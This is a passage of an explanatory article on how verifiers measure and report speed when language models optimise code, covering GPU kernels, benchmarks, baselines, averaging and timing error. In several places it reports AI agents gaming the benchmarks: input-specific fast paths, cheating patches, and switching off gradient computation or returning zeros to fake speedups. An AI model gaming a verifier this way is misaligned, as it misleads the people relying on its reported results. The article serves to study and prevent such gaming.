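# Performance feedback for automated code optimisation: what a verifier must tell a model about speed

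## What a performance verifier does and what it can measure

Code optimisation means rewriting a program so that it does the same work in less time, or with less memory or energy. Programmers have long done this by hand, with help from compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Large language models now do part of this work by reading the code and writing a changed version. Reading the code is not enough to establish whether the new version still works or runs faster on a given machine, so a separate program, the verifier, must build, run and measure it.

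The baseline is the version of the code that a change is compared against. The speedup is the baseline's run time divided by the changed code's run time, so 2× means half the time. The workload is the set of inputs and calls on which both versions run. The harness is the part of the verifier that runs both versions under fixed conditions and times them. A change's speed counts only after the change passes a correctness gate, a set of tests on the code's output.

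### The loop of proposing, verifying and revising

The model and verifier work in a loop. The model proposes a change, the verifier runs it and returns a result, and the model revises. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to whole software repositories. The model starts with a summary of where the unmodified program spends its time. It then explores the repository and submits a set of edits, called a patch. A controller applies the patch, rebuilds the software and runs the tests that the edits could affect. If the build or a test fails, the controller returns the error output to the model. Otherwise, it times the workload, measures again where the time goes, and returns both results. The model can submit up to five patches, and the controller keeps the fastest correct one.

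One of their tasks was to speed up a string-replacement function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The first two patches added shortcuts in Python. The third moved the work into a custom C routine, and the fourth refined that routine to reach a 5.87× speedup. The fifth reached 5.85×, a difference that may be only measurement noise. Across GSO, a benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks from ten Python projects, the average speedup rose from 2.5× at the first submission to 6.4× at the fifth. The number of tasks that hit a failed build or test along the way fell from 53 to 5, though part of that drop may be because some tasks had run out of budget by then.

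The loop copies what human engineers do. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert measures the program, recognises a pattern in the measurements, works out the cause, makes a targeted change and measures again. The bottleneck, which is the resource or piece of code that limits overall speed, moves after each success, so old measurements are soon out of date. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that its agent may change only one kind of thing per round, such as the memory layout or the choice of instructions. This slows the search, but any change in run time can then be traced in the log to one kind of edit.

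### Why speed is harder to verify than correctness

A correctness test passes or fails, usually with the same result each time, but run times vary from one run to the next. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the causes: how the operating system schedules work on the processor, what the caches hold, and how much other programs compete for memory bandwidth.

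Whether a patch measures as faster can also depend on the machine and the run. Chen and colleagues took 740 optimisation tasks from three benchmarks, each with a reference patch from the project's own developers, and replayed every patch three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patch beat the original code in all twelve replays for 91 of 102 tasks in GSO, 470 of 498 in SWE-fficiency, and only 48 of 140 in SWE-Perf. (Six patches, four in GSO and two in SWE-Perf, could not complete every replay and count as failures here.) SWE-Perf's timings were slightly steadier than those of the other two benchmarks, but its median patch changed the run time by only 0.03%, while a typical patch's result varied by about 1.4 percentage points from replay to replay. An effect that small can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, however careful the correctness tests are.

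Speed also depends on the input. In *Navigate, Understand, Communicate*, Baltes, Moseler and colleagues (2017) watched developers look for documented performance bugs, including one in a Java method that returns the elements two collections have in common. The method's running time grows with the square of the collections' size if both are plain lists, but only linearly if the second is a hash set, which can look up an element in constant time. The output is correct in both cases. A verifier that timed the method only on hash sets would miss the bug.

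Running time also depends on the state of the system. A Java program starts out in an interpreter, which is slow. Once a function has run often enough, a just-in-time compiler translates it into machine code while the program is running (Yi, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs*). The same function with the same input can therefore take much longer on its first call than on its ten-thousandth. Both times are correct, and which one matters depends on how people use the program.

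Unlike correctness, performance has no right answer to compare against. Yi and colleagues define a functional bug in such a compiler as compiled code that means something different from the original. They can define a performance bug only as unexpected speed, relative to a limit that users or developers set or to another run. In the 191 bug reports they studied, people usually noticed the problem by comparing with an earlier version or with an equivalent run that went faster. Processor designers have the same problem. *Automatic Microprocessor Performance Bug Detection* (2020) points out that a performance bug can slow a chip by less than the gain from one processor generation to the next, so the new chip still beats the old one and the bug goes unnoticed. A code change can hide a loss in the same way, since a speedup above 1× shows only that the new version beat the baseline.

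There is also no test that passes once the code is fast enough. Baltes and colleagues write that with performance there are only better and worse solutions. People struggle with this as much as models do. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), a study of optimisation proposals in open-source projects, found that both human and AI contributors seldom backed their claims with numbers.

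### Three questions a verifier can answer

Someone who has just measured a change may want to know whether to accept it, what to change next, or how much improvement is left. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

In an invented example, a program reads a file of records, removes the duplicates and prints a report. The baseline takes 140 milliseconds. Two models each submit a change, and both changed versions take 100 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4×. The table breaks down these times.

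| Step | Baseline | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Removing duplicates | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Printing the report | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 |

Change A replaces a slow search for duplicates with a fast one, which removes the bottleneck. Change B keeps the file's contents in memory after the first call, which saves time in the harness because it uses the same file on every call. Both versions print the right report and pass the correctness gate, but a user who brings a new file each time still waits 140 milliseconds with change B. The 1.4× figure alone can help decide, at most, whether to accept a change, and here even that decision also requires a check on how the time was saved.

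The 1.4× figure doesn't show what to optimise next. After change A, most of the remaining time is spent reading and printing. After change B, assuming that real users do reopen the same file and the saving is genuine, the duplicate search still takes the most time. A model given only "1.4×" can't distinguish these cases. Neither the figure nor the table shows the shortest time the job could take on the machine, either. If that limit is 90 milliseconds, change A leaves little room for improvement, but if it is 5 milliseconds, almost all of the possible improvement remains.

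Published results show the same gaps. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui and Ma (2026) ran seven combinations of model and agent software on twelve long optimisation tasks. They concluded that raw speedup is unsafe as a score, because some of the large gains came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. Yang and colleagues use a timer to determine whether an edit made the code faster, and measurements from inside the processor to choose what kind of edit to try next.

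How much faster the code could still run often goes unexamined. Deng and colleagues found that agents stop once a patch passes the tests and shows a noticeable speedup, where a human expert would know that more was possible. Code can also be much faster than a baseline and still far slower than the hardware allows. In Yang and colleagues' tests on code for graphics processors, the best of six agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the automatic compiler of the machine-learning library PyTorch by a factor of about three on the median task. Its overall score, weighted towards the operations that take up most time in production, was still only 10.7% of what the hardware allows. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures code against the hardware's limits as well as against a software baseline, which anyone can replace with a better one.

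### Kernels, profiles, counters and the roofline

Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many similar calculations at once, and modern AI systems run mostly on GPUs. A kernel is a function that the main processor launches on the GPU, where thousands of threads execute it in parallel. The example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* adds two arrays of numbers, with the additions spread over the threads. A GPU has several levels of memory. Each thread has its own registers. Each multiprocessor, one of the many units that make up the chip, has a small store divided between a cache and "shared memory", which the programmer controls, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*. All the multiprocessors share a larger cache called L2, which holds 40 megabytes on the A100 chip, and the largest and slowest level is global memory, according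 to NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher*. Two kernels can do identical arithmetic and differ greatly in speed because one repeatedly reads numbers from global memory that the other keeps in faster memory.

A profile records how a program's run time divides among its parts. Profilers commonly interrupt the program at regular intervals and record which function is running and which functions called it. Deng and colleagues do this 100 times a second for ten seconds, which gives about 1,000 snapshots, so a function that appears in 300 of them accounts for roughly 30% of the time. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) uses flame graphs, which draw each function as a bar whose width shows its share of the snapshots. A profile usually gives each function's total time, which includes the functions it calls, and its self time, which excludes them. If a function's total time is 80% of the run time but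 its self time is only 2%, optimising its own lines will achieve very little, so the model should look at the functions it calls or find a way to call the function less often.

Hardware counters can help explain why code is slow once a profile has shown where the time goes. A counter is a register in the processor that counts events such as bytes moved, cache misses (requests for data that the cache did not hold) or stalled cycles. If a loop takes most of the run time and cache misses are high, rearranging the data may help. If misses are low and the arithmetic units are always busy, the loop needs less arithmetic. Zaeed, Islam and Inđić (2025) note in *OPAL* that a modern chip has hundreds of counters, many of them redundant or irrelevant to the problem, and that a counter by itself does not point to a line of code. Their system therefore adds samples of stalled instructions, which point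 to specific lines.

The roofline model estimates the shortest possible run time from the arithmetic to be done, the bytes to be moved and the machine's peak rates. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, start from the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory, which they call operational intensity. The speed it can attain is then

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{peak bandwidth} \times \text{operational intensity}).$$

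On a graph this makes a slope that rises to a flat line, hence the name. Code under the slope is memory-bound because it waits for data, while code under the flat part is compute-bound because arithmetic limits its speed.

Suppose a GPU can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and move 8 trillion bytes a second. Code has to do 125 operations per byte moved before arithmetic becomes the limit. Adding two arrays of 4-byte numbers takes only one operation per 12 bytes, because each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so data movement is the limit. For arrays of a billion numbers, the additions alone would take a microsecond, while moving the 12 billion bytes takes 1.5 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the hardware limit for this task is the longer time, 1.5 milliseconds.

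A model can use that figure to decide whether to keep optimising and what to change. If its kernel takes 1.6 milliseconds, it may as well stop. If the kernel takes 6, the problem is how the data moves, since better arithmetic could save at most a microsecond. Multiplying two large matrices is limited by arithmetic instead. For square matrices of 2-byte numbers with $n$ rows, the work is about $2n^3$ operations on $6n^2$ bytes, or $n/3$ operations per byte if each matrix crosses the memory bus only once. On this machine, arithmetic becomes the limit above roughly 375 rows. The limit on a kernel can also change with its input. Yang and colleagues give the example of an operation in language models that is memory-bound when it handles one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compute-bound on large batches.

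The limit holds only for the task as stated. If the program then adds a third array to the sum, two separate kernels move 24 bytes per element, while a single kernel that does both additions moves 16. Separate rooflines for the two additions would show both kernels close to their limits, but would not show the possible 1.5× gain from combining them.

### Why a single number was enough for older tools

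Automatic optimisers existed long before language models, and most used a single measure of performance as feedback. An autotuner takes a kernel with adjustable settings, such as the size of the blocks in which it processes data, tries many combinations and keeps the fastest. Williams and colleagues used such tuners for their measurements in 2008. A superoptimiser searches through sequences of machine instructions for the fastest one that computes the same function. In both cases the designers fixed in advance what the program could try. The search used the run time, or an estimate of it, only to rank the candidates, and could not have used an explanation of why one was slow.

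Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) formally state the difference between classical search methods and language models in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*. A classical search method picks its next candidate from its internal state, $x_{k+1} = q(\theta_k)$, and updates $\theta_k$ after every measurement. A language model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the run, and its next candidate is $x_{k+1} = q(\theta, c_k)$, where $c_k$ is the text in its context, including earlier attempts and their results. A measurement can therefore influence the next candidate only through that text. The text can contain a compiler error or a profile as well as a single number, and the model can connect a finding such as "most of the time goes on waiting for memory" with techniques from its training.

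Redko and colleagues also had three models search for the minimum of unknown mathematical functions, with 50 guesses each and only their earlier guesses and the resulting values as feedback. The models tended to stay close to the best point found so far. That was enough on artificial functions with many good valleys, where on average they beat CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, on 82 problems out of 100. They lost to CMA-ES 60 to 40 on problems from physics, where good solutions are isolated, and 35 to 13 on a set of five-dimensional test functions. So a number alone can guide the search, but it does little to move the model out of a mediocre region. There is also direct evidence for richer feedback. With profiles and repeated verification, Deng and colleagues' agent matched human experts on about twice as many GSO tasks as a standard agent did.

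Still, a model can use an explanation only if it knows how to act on it. Redko and colleagues had models write GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's widely used programming language, and in the internal language of TVM, a machine-learning compiler. The share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose from one round of feedback to the next in CUDA but fell in TVM's language, which the models had probably seen far less often. TVM's own tuner, a mechanical search that mutates kernels and times the promising ones, beat the model on about 70% of kernels with unusual input sizes. Small models may gain little from explanations for a similar reason. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on GPU kernels, found that generating more candidates and selecting among them with a compile-and-run verifier worked better than having the model reason for longer.

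## Choosing the baseline, the workload and the score

A speedup compares two run times on one workload, so the same code can look good or bad depending on the baseline and inputs. When a benchmark has many tasks, the averaging method alone can change the overall score by a factor of eight.

### Four benchmarks

KernelBench (Ouyang et al., 2025) tests whether a model can write a GPU kernel that runs faster than the PyTorch code it is given and produces the same output. Its three main levels contain 100 single operations (such as matrix multiplication), 100 short chains of operations, and 50 whole neural networks.

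In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of ten open-source projects for changes that made the code much faster, and turned 102 of them into tasks. An agent gets the code from before the change and one performance test, and its patch has to match the speed of the developers' patch.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to build 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing. In each task, the agent has to make one slow script faster while the library's existing tests still pass.

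SOL-ExecBench consists of 235 kernel problems that Lin and colleagues extracted from 124 AI models, often with about 16 input sizes per problem. A kernel's score depends on how much of the gap between a software baseline and the hardware limit it closes.

### How the PyTorch baseline changes the result

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have ordinary cores, which work on one number at a time, and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step and are much faster. For 32-bit data, tensor cores have a mode called TF32, which shortens each number to 19 bits before multiplying. The loss of accuracy is negligible for most neural networks, and large matrix multiplications can run up to eight times as fast. A PyTorch user can switch TF32 on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench baseline leaves it off. A model can therefore be credited with a large speedup for a kernel that does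 little more than call NVIDIA's matrix library in TF32 mode.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It gave seven models each KernelBench problem in a single prompt, took five samples per problem, kept the fastest correct one, and ran everything on H200 GPUs. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The study then switched TF32 on in the baseline and made the correctness check stricter by varying the values in the test inputs. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88×, slower than PyTorch but still the best of the seven. Under these stricter rules, no model's average reached 1× at any KernelBench level.

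The effect of each change depends on the type of problem. On the chains of operations at Level 2, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations at Level 1, the stricter tests lowered it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate the run time at Level 2. Level 1 has many simpler operations. Their baseline hardly changes, but a model can more easily find shortcuts for them that work only on the test inputs.

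Whether the baseline should use TF32 depends on whether the changed code may use it. KernelBench's correctness gate accepts small numerical differences, including those from TF32, so a model may use TF32 and it makes sense to let the baseline use it too. Someone who needs full 32-bit precision should keep the slower baseline without TF32 and make the gate strict enough to reject code that uses it.

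An average below 1× also hides real gains. GPT-5.5 still beat the stronger baseline on 53% of problems, mainly those where moving data takes most of the time. One example is GELU, a function that neural networks apply to every number in an array. PyTorch ran the problem's version of it as seven kernels, each of which read the array from memory and wrote it back. GPT-5.5 combined all seven steps in one kernel and was 8.5 times as fast. This technique is called fusion, and TF32 has no effect on it.

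Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup at Level 2, so it could beat a baseline that already used tensor cores. This average isn't perfectly comparable with the 32-bit one, because each covers only the problems the model solved, which were 84.5% of Level 2 in BF16 and 99% in 32-bit.

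These results don't show the limit of what agents can do, because the seven models wrote their kernels without seeing compiler errors, test results or run times. GPT-5.5, one of the seven, comfortably beat PyTorch's compiler when it received measurements after each attempt in Yang and colleagues' tests, although those tests used a different set of tasks.

PyTorch's compiler is a stronger baseline than the ordinary "eager" mode that Zhang and colleagues used. Eager mode launches a kernel for each operation in turn, whereas the compiler fuses operations automatically. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its system with both baselines. In that system, a model repeatedly writes, tests and times kernels, and after several attempts it starts afresh with a short summary of what it has learned. With the open-weight model GLM-5 and 15 attempts per task, the system beat eager mode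 on 97 of the 100 Level 2 tasks but beat the compiler on only 76.

An even harder baseline is a library that specialists have tuned for years. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents replace 110 of PyTorch's built-in operations, 50 kernels from vLLM (software for running language models) and 50 routines from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 0.86× the speed of PyTorch, 1.02× that of vLLM and 0.51× that of cuBLAS. Two other agents with the same model also did best against vLLM and worst against cuBLAS. The operations differ too, so better tuning doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the existing code was much easier to beat in vLLM than in cuBLAS, and a model told which of the two it is being compared with can better judge whether to rewrite a routine or leave it alone.

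### Memory as a hidden cost

A kernel can run faster by using more memory. Zhang and colleagues recorded peak memory, the most GPU memory that PyTorch had set aside at any moment during a run. They point out that a kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash in production, where many operations share one GPU.

GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases. The model saved memory on 82% of the single operations at Level 1, 64% of the chains at Level 2 and 36% of the full networks at Level 3. Many of these savings did not make the code faster. Fusion avoids storing intermediate results, which shortens the run time only if moving data was the bottleneck.

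Some kernels were slower and also used more memory. In a small three-layer network, Gemini 3 Flash stored the weights in transposed form to avoid transposing them on every call, but NVIDIA's library already handled this with almost no overhead. The new version used 1.8 times as much memory and ran at 0.26× the speed. A verifier that returned only run time would show the slowdown but not the extra memory, and it would show no problem with a kernel that used more memory but ran faster. PyTorch already tracks peak memory, so adding it to the feedback takes very little work.

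### Visible and hidden workloads

GSO and SWE-fficiency both give the agent one script to speed up. SWE-fficiency uses that script as the only workload for the score, while GSO's evaluation also includes tests that the agent never saw, which call the same function in other ways.

The two teams also wrote their workloads differently. Shetty and colleagues had a language model write performance tests, ran them on the code before and after the developers' change, and kept changes that gave clear gains on several tests. Ma and colleagues wrote each script by hand, because scripts from language models often failed to reproduce the speedup that the developers had reported. They kept a task only if the gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. They did not time a project's unit tests, because these have to be quick and seldom exercise the slow parts of the code. SWE-Perf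 does time unit tests, which may help explain why its typical reference patch hardly changes the run time.

Hidden workloads guard against agents' common habit of optimising only for the visible input. Shetty and colleagues saw agents add fast paths for the specific input they were given, and Ma and colleagues found that agents preferred small, input-specific edits to the deeper changes that experts make. For instance, if the visible script sorts a list that is already in order, a check for that case makes the script very fast but doesn't speed up the sorting of unordered lists.

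Deng and colleagues ran the same agent on GSO and on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency. After they removed cheating patches, the agent matched the human expert on 39% of GSO tasks and 74% of the SWE-fficiency sample. They attribute the difference to GSO's hidden workloads. But GSO is harder in other ways. Its median expert patch is 140 lines long, compared with 20 in the SWE-fficiency sample, and 59% of its expert patches touch code in languages other than Python, compared with 12%.

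Their breakdown by language helps to separate these explanations. On the GSO tasks that need only Python, a standard agent, OpenHands, matched the expert 31% of the time, slightly more than its 26% on the SWE-fficiency sample. So those GSO tasks weren't harder for an agent without repeated feedback. Deng and colleagues' agent, which got that feedback from runs of the visible script, reached 50% on the Python-only GSO tasks and 74% on the SWE-fficiency sample. The feedback therefore helped much more on SWE-fficiency, where the visible script alone decided the score. The agent may have partly tuned its code to the script, which would produce this pattern, although the longer GSO patches could also explain some of it. Scoring the same SWE-fficiency patches on fresh inputs would test this directly.

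Hiding the workload can go too far, because specialising for known inputs is often legitimate. Zhang and colleagues varied the values in their test inputs but kept the array sizes fixed, since GPU programmers routinely write kernels for one size. Lin and colleagues instead varied the sizes, typically with batches of 1 to 64 and sequences of 128 to 8,192 tokens.

The right choice depends on how the code will be used. A language model, for example, first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates one token at a time. Zeng and colleagues describe an attention kernel written for the first phase that did not apply in the second, so its speedup covered only part of each request. They therefore treat the two phases as separate tasks and weight each by how often it occurs in the real workload. A verifier can similarly tell the optimising model which sizes and kinds of input occur in practice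 without revealing the exact test inputs, so that the model can specialise its code for real use but not for the test.

### Isolated kernels and whole applications

People rarely wait for a kernel on its own. They wait for an application in which the kernel takes up some fraction of the time. If that fraction is $p$ and the kernel becomes $s$ times as fast, the application speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

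This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a kernel takes 8% of the run time and a model makes it three times as fast. The other 92% is unchanged and the 8% shrinks to 2.7%, so the new run time is 94.7% of the old one and the speedup is about 1.06×. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the speedup would only be 1.09×. The same threefold improvement to code that takes 80% of the time would give 2.1×. Given $p$, a model can therefore calculate the largest possible speedup from a piece of code before trying to optimise it.

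The formula can also be used to check explanations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 fused a matrix multiplication and the four small operations after it into one kernel, which ran at 0.21× in TF32 and 1.70× in BF16. They attribute the difference to the multiplication time, which is roughly 0.8 milliseconds in TF32 and 0.4 in BF16, while the small operations add about 0.15 in both cases. Fusion does matter more when the multiplication is faster, but these figures can't be the whole explanation. Removing the small operations entirely would give at most 1.19× in TF32 (0.95/0.80) and 1.38× in BF16 (0.55/0.40), which is less than the measured 1.70×. The 0.21× result means the fused version took about 4.5 milliseconds in TF32, so something else in it must have been very slow. A breakdown of its run time would have shown what that was.

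*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of how often isolated kernel speedups carry over to full-model training. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, optimised 43 GPU kernels over 100 steps each. The agents could see the speedup of the kernel on its own, but not the training speed of a full model that used it. In 73.8% of cases the isolated speedup improved and the training speed did not. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

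Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking. Some surely are, such as when an agent makes a kernel look faster by switching off the calculation of gradients, which leaves it useless for training. But Amdahl's law also leads us to expect many failures without any hacking. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 1% of training time makes training about half a percent faster, and ordinary timing variation can easily turn that gain into a measured loss. The study also counts runs in which the private test failed outright. The 73.8% is therefore better evidence of how often isolated speedups are misleading than of how often models hack the reward.

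Amdahl's law assumes that the kernel behaves the same inside the application as outside it, which isn't always true. Zeng and colleagues had an agent optimise one convolution layer from an image-recognition network. The new kernel was clearly faster when timed alone, but it made the full network slower. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its input from the GPU's main memory. In the network, much of that input was still in the cache because the previous layer had just produced it, so the original code was already fast. The agent had optimised a kind of memory access that rarely happened in the network. Both $p$ and $s$ should therefore be measured inside the application.

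Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, did all their timing that way. Their 31 tasks come from changes that developers merged into PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, another program for running language models. Each task involves a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code. An agent wrote the kernel, and the researchers put it back into the original software. To succeed, the kernel had to pass the unit tests, preserve the language model's accuracy, and keep both the time to the first token and the time per later token within about 2% of the developers' version.

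Across five model set-ups, agents passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks but succeeded on only 19%. On about a quarter of tasks, then, the code passed its tests but made the whole system less accurate or slower. In one case, the model's kernel always ran a calculation that the developers' version skipped when it wasn't needed.

Huang and colleagues measured speedup against the final human patch, which kernel experts had reviewed, so 1× means as good as the expert rather than no improvement. Among kernels that passed the unit tests, the average speedup was 1.06× for the first token and 0.96× for later ones. The first-token average is raised considerably by GPT-5.4's 1.375×, which comes from a small number of correct kernels. The other four set-ups average 0.98×.

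But end-to-end timing can hide a slow kernel. If a kernel takes 8% of the run time and the model's version takes 20% longer than the expert's, the application still runs at 0.984× its speed with the expert's kernel, which is within Huang and colleagues' 2% allowance. Their timings varied by about 1% between runs, so a much tighter limit would reject good kernels by chance. A verifier should report both the kernel's own time, which can show whether an edit improved the code, and the application's time, which can show whether the improvement matters.

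Whole-application gains can be large when the search starts from the application, but they still need to be measured against a strong baseline. Zeng and colleagues profiled ten language models, chose the parts that took the most time, and kept a new kernel only if the full model became faster. Compared with eager PyTorch, the average speedup was 3.91× on A100 GPUs and 6.98× on the newer H100s, with individual results from 1.24× to 32.8×. The largest was for Mamba, a type of model that processes text with a running state in place of attention. Specialists have already written fast kernels for Mamba, and their system matched or beat those kernels in only some settings.

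### Comparing a patch with the expert's

A raw speedup means little across different tasks, because 2× is excellent where an expert managed 1.5× and poor where the expert managed 50×. Ma and colleagues therefore divide the model's speedup by the expert's:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{speedup of the model's patch}}{\text{speedup of the expert's patch}}.$$

If the expert made the code 5 times as fast and the model made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. A score of 1 means the model matched the expert, and a score above 1 means it did better. If the patch breaks a test, Ma and colleagues score it as though the code had not changed, which gives 1 divided by the expert's speedup.

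Shetty and colleagues turn a similar ratio into a pass-or-fail test. A patch passes if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. They call the share of tasks passed on the first try the expert-matching rate, or Opt@1. In GSO's first results, from May 2025, no agent reached an Opt@1 of 5%. The best agent, running Claude 4, produced a correct patch on 70% of tasks, so most of its failures were correct patches that were too slow.

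The expert-matching rate is easy to understand, and no single task can distort it. But it treats a patch at 94% of the expert's speed the same as one that changes nothing, and a patch three times as fast as the expert's the same as one that just passes. Ma and colleagues chose the continuous score partly because a pass rate stops distinguishing between models once most of them pass. The ratio is also more useful than a pass or fail to a model in the middle of a search, because it shows whether the last edit brought the code closer to the expert's speed.

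Neither is available for new code, because nobody has written the expert's patch yet. Outside a benchmark, a verifier has to rely on the speedup over the existing code and, where possible, an estimate of the hardware limit.

### Averaging speedups

There are three common ways to average speedups $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by $n$. The other two are

$$\text{geometric mean} = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{n}{1/s_1 + \cdots + 1/s_n}.$$

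Shetty and colleagues give an example in which one test becomes ten times slower (0.1×) and another a thousand times faster. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is about 500, the geometric mean is 10 and the harmonic mean is 0.2. If each test originally took one second, the pair now takes about ten seconds instead of two, so a user who runs both equally often gets an overall speedup of 0.2×. This is why GSO combines the tests within a task by the harmonic mean. A model that is still revising its patch should also get the separate times, because no average would show which test became slower.

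The geometric mean is useful for comparing two models that solve the same tasks, because the ratio between their geometric means is the same whatever the baseline. This isn't true of the other two averages.

Zeng and colleagues' results for GLM-5 on the 100 KernelBench Level 2 tasks show how far apart the summaries can be:

| Summary | Against eager PyTorch | Against PyTorch's compiler |
|---|---|---|
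| Arithmetic mean | 22.2× | 24.7× |
| Geometric mean | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| Median | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Tasks with any speedup | 97% | 76% |

The compiler looks easier to beat by the arithmetic mean, but the other three rows show the opposite. A few very large speedups cause this difference. In a set of 100 tasks, a single 200× speedup adds two points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean by only about 5%. Such values can come from faults in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 problems whose correct answer is zero for every input, so a kernel that just returns zeros can record a speedup of 30× to 200×. They excluded those problems, while Zeng and colleagues used all 100 tasks. If the eager baseline here also ran with TF32 off, as in the standard KernelBench rules, that would have raised every value in the table's first column.

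The harmonic mean has the reverse problem, since one very low value can dominate it. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the scores relative to the expert. Suppose a model matches the expert on one task, for a score of 1.0, and submits a wrong patch on another where the expert gained 10×, for a score of 0.1. The harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2}{1/0.1 + 1/1.0} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 0.18,$$

while the arithmetic mean is 0.55 and the expert-matching rate is 50%. If the expert had gained only 1.2× on the second task, the same mistake would have scored 0.83 and the harmonic mean would have been 0.91. The effect doesn't vanish with more tasks, either. A model that matches the expert on 99 tasks out of 100, and breaks one where the expert gained 100×, gets 0.50.

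The reciprocal of this score is the average ratio of the model's runtime to the expert's, with failed patches counted at the original speed. Ma and colleagues' best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, so its code took on average about 4.4 times as long as the expert's. But a correct patch that makes the code slightly slower scores below a patch that breaks it, because the broken one counts as no change. Deng and colleagues reported the expert-matching rate for both benchmarks, because a few tasks with large expert gains could otherwise decide the result.

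Leaving failures out of the average causes a different distortion. Zang and colleagues compute each agent's mean speedup only over the operations it solved. AutoKernel, running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 47% of the operations and had the highest mean in their comparison, 1.02×. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 87% and averaged 0.78×. Claude Code may be worse at optimisation, or it may have solved harder operations on which any kernel would be slow. Zang and colleagues warn against ranking methods by this figure. A fair comparison would use only the operations that both agents solved, or give every failure a score, as SWE-fficiency does.

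KernelBench's own measure, fast$_p$, avoids the problem. It is the share of all tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline, so a failure lowers the score and a huge speedup counts no more than one just above $p$. Deng and colleagues report their GSO results similarly: 96% of the final patches were correct, 78% were at least 1.2 times as fast as the original code, and 44% matched the expert, or 39% after they removed the patches that cheated.

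## Measuring run time reliably

Speedups are ratios of measured times, so any timing error affects the score. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2024) tested how large the error can be by timing 500 pairs of identical programs with a tool called hyperfine. Every speedup should have been 1×, but the mean was 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. Part of the excess comes from averaging ratios, since one pair at 2× and another at 0.5× average 1.25×. But a model rewarded on these measurements would still have been rewarded for many programs it had not changed.

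Some timing errors are noise, which differs from run to run and shrinks when the harness averages many runs. Others are bias, which is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

### Clock frequency, warm-up and cache contents

A processor raises its clock frequency when it is cool and lowers it when it reaches a temperature or power limit. If the harness times the baseline on a cool chip and then the changed code on a hot one, the change looks worse than it is. Lin and colleagues avoid this by locking the clock of NVIDIA's B200 GPU at 1,500 MHz. The times can then be compared with each other, but not with times in production, where the clock is free to vary. A lower core clock also slows arithmetic more than it slows main memory, so locking can change which of two kernels is faster.

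The first calls to a piece of code often do work that later calls skip, such as compiling it, loading it and reserving memory. Harnesses therefore make some untimed warm-up calls before measuring. If a verifier times only the first call so that a program can't benefit from saved results, the score includes this start-up time.

When a kernel is called repeatedly on the same data, it may also read its input from main memory on the first call but from the much faster L2 cache on the second. Clearing the cache before each timed run makes the starting conditions the same, but not necessarily realistic. For example, much of the input to Zeng and colleagues' convolution layer was already in the cache when the layer ran inside the full network. A verifier can clear the cache when it times the kernel by itself, but not when it times the application.

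### Asynchronous execution and very short kernels

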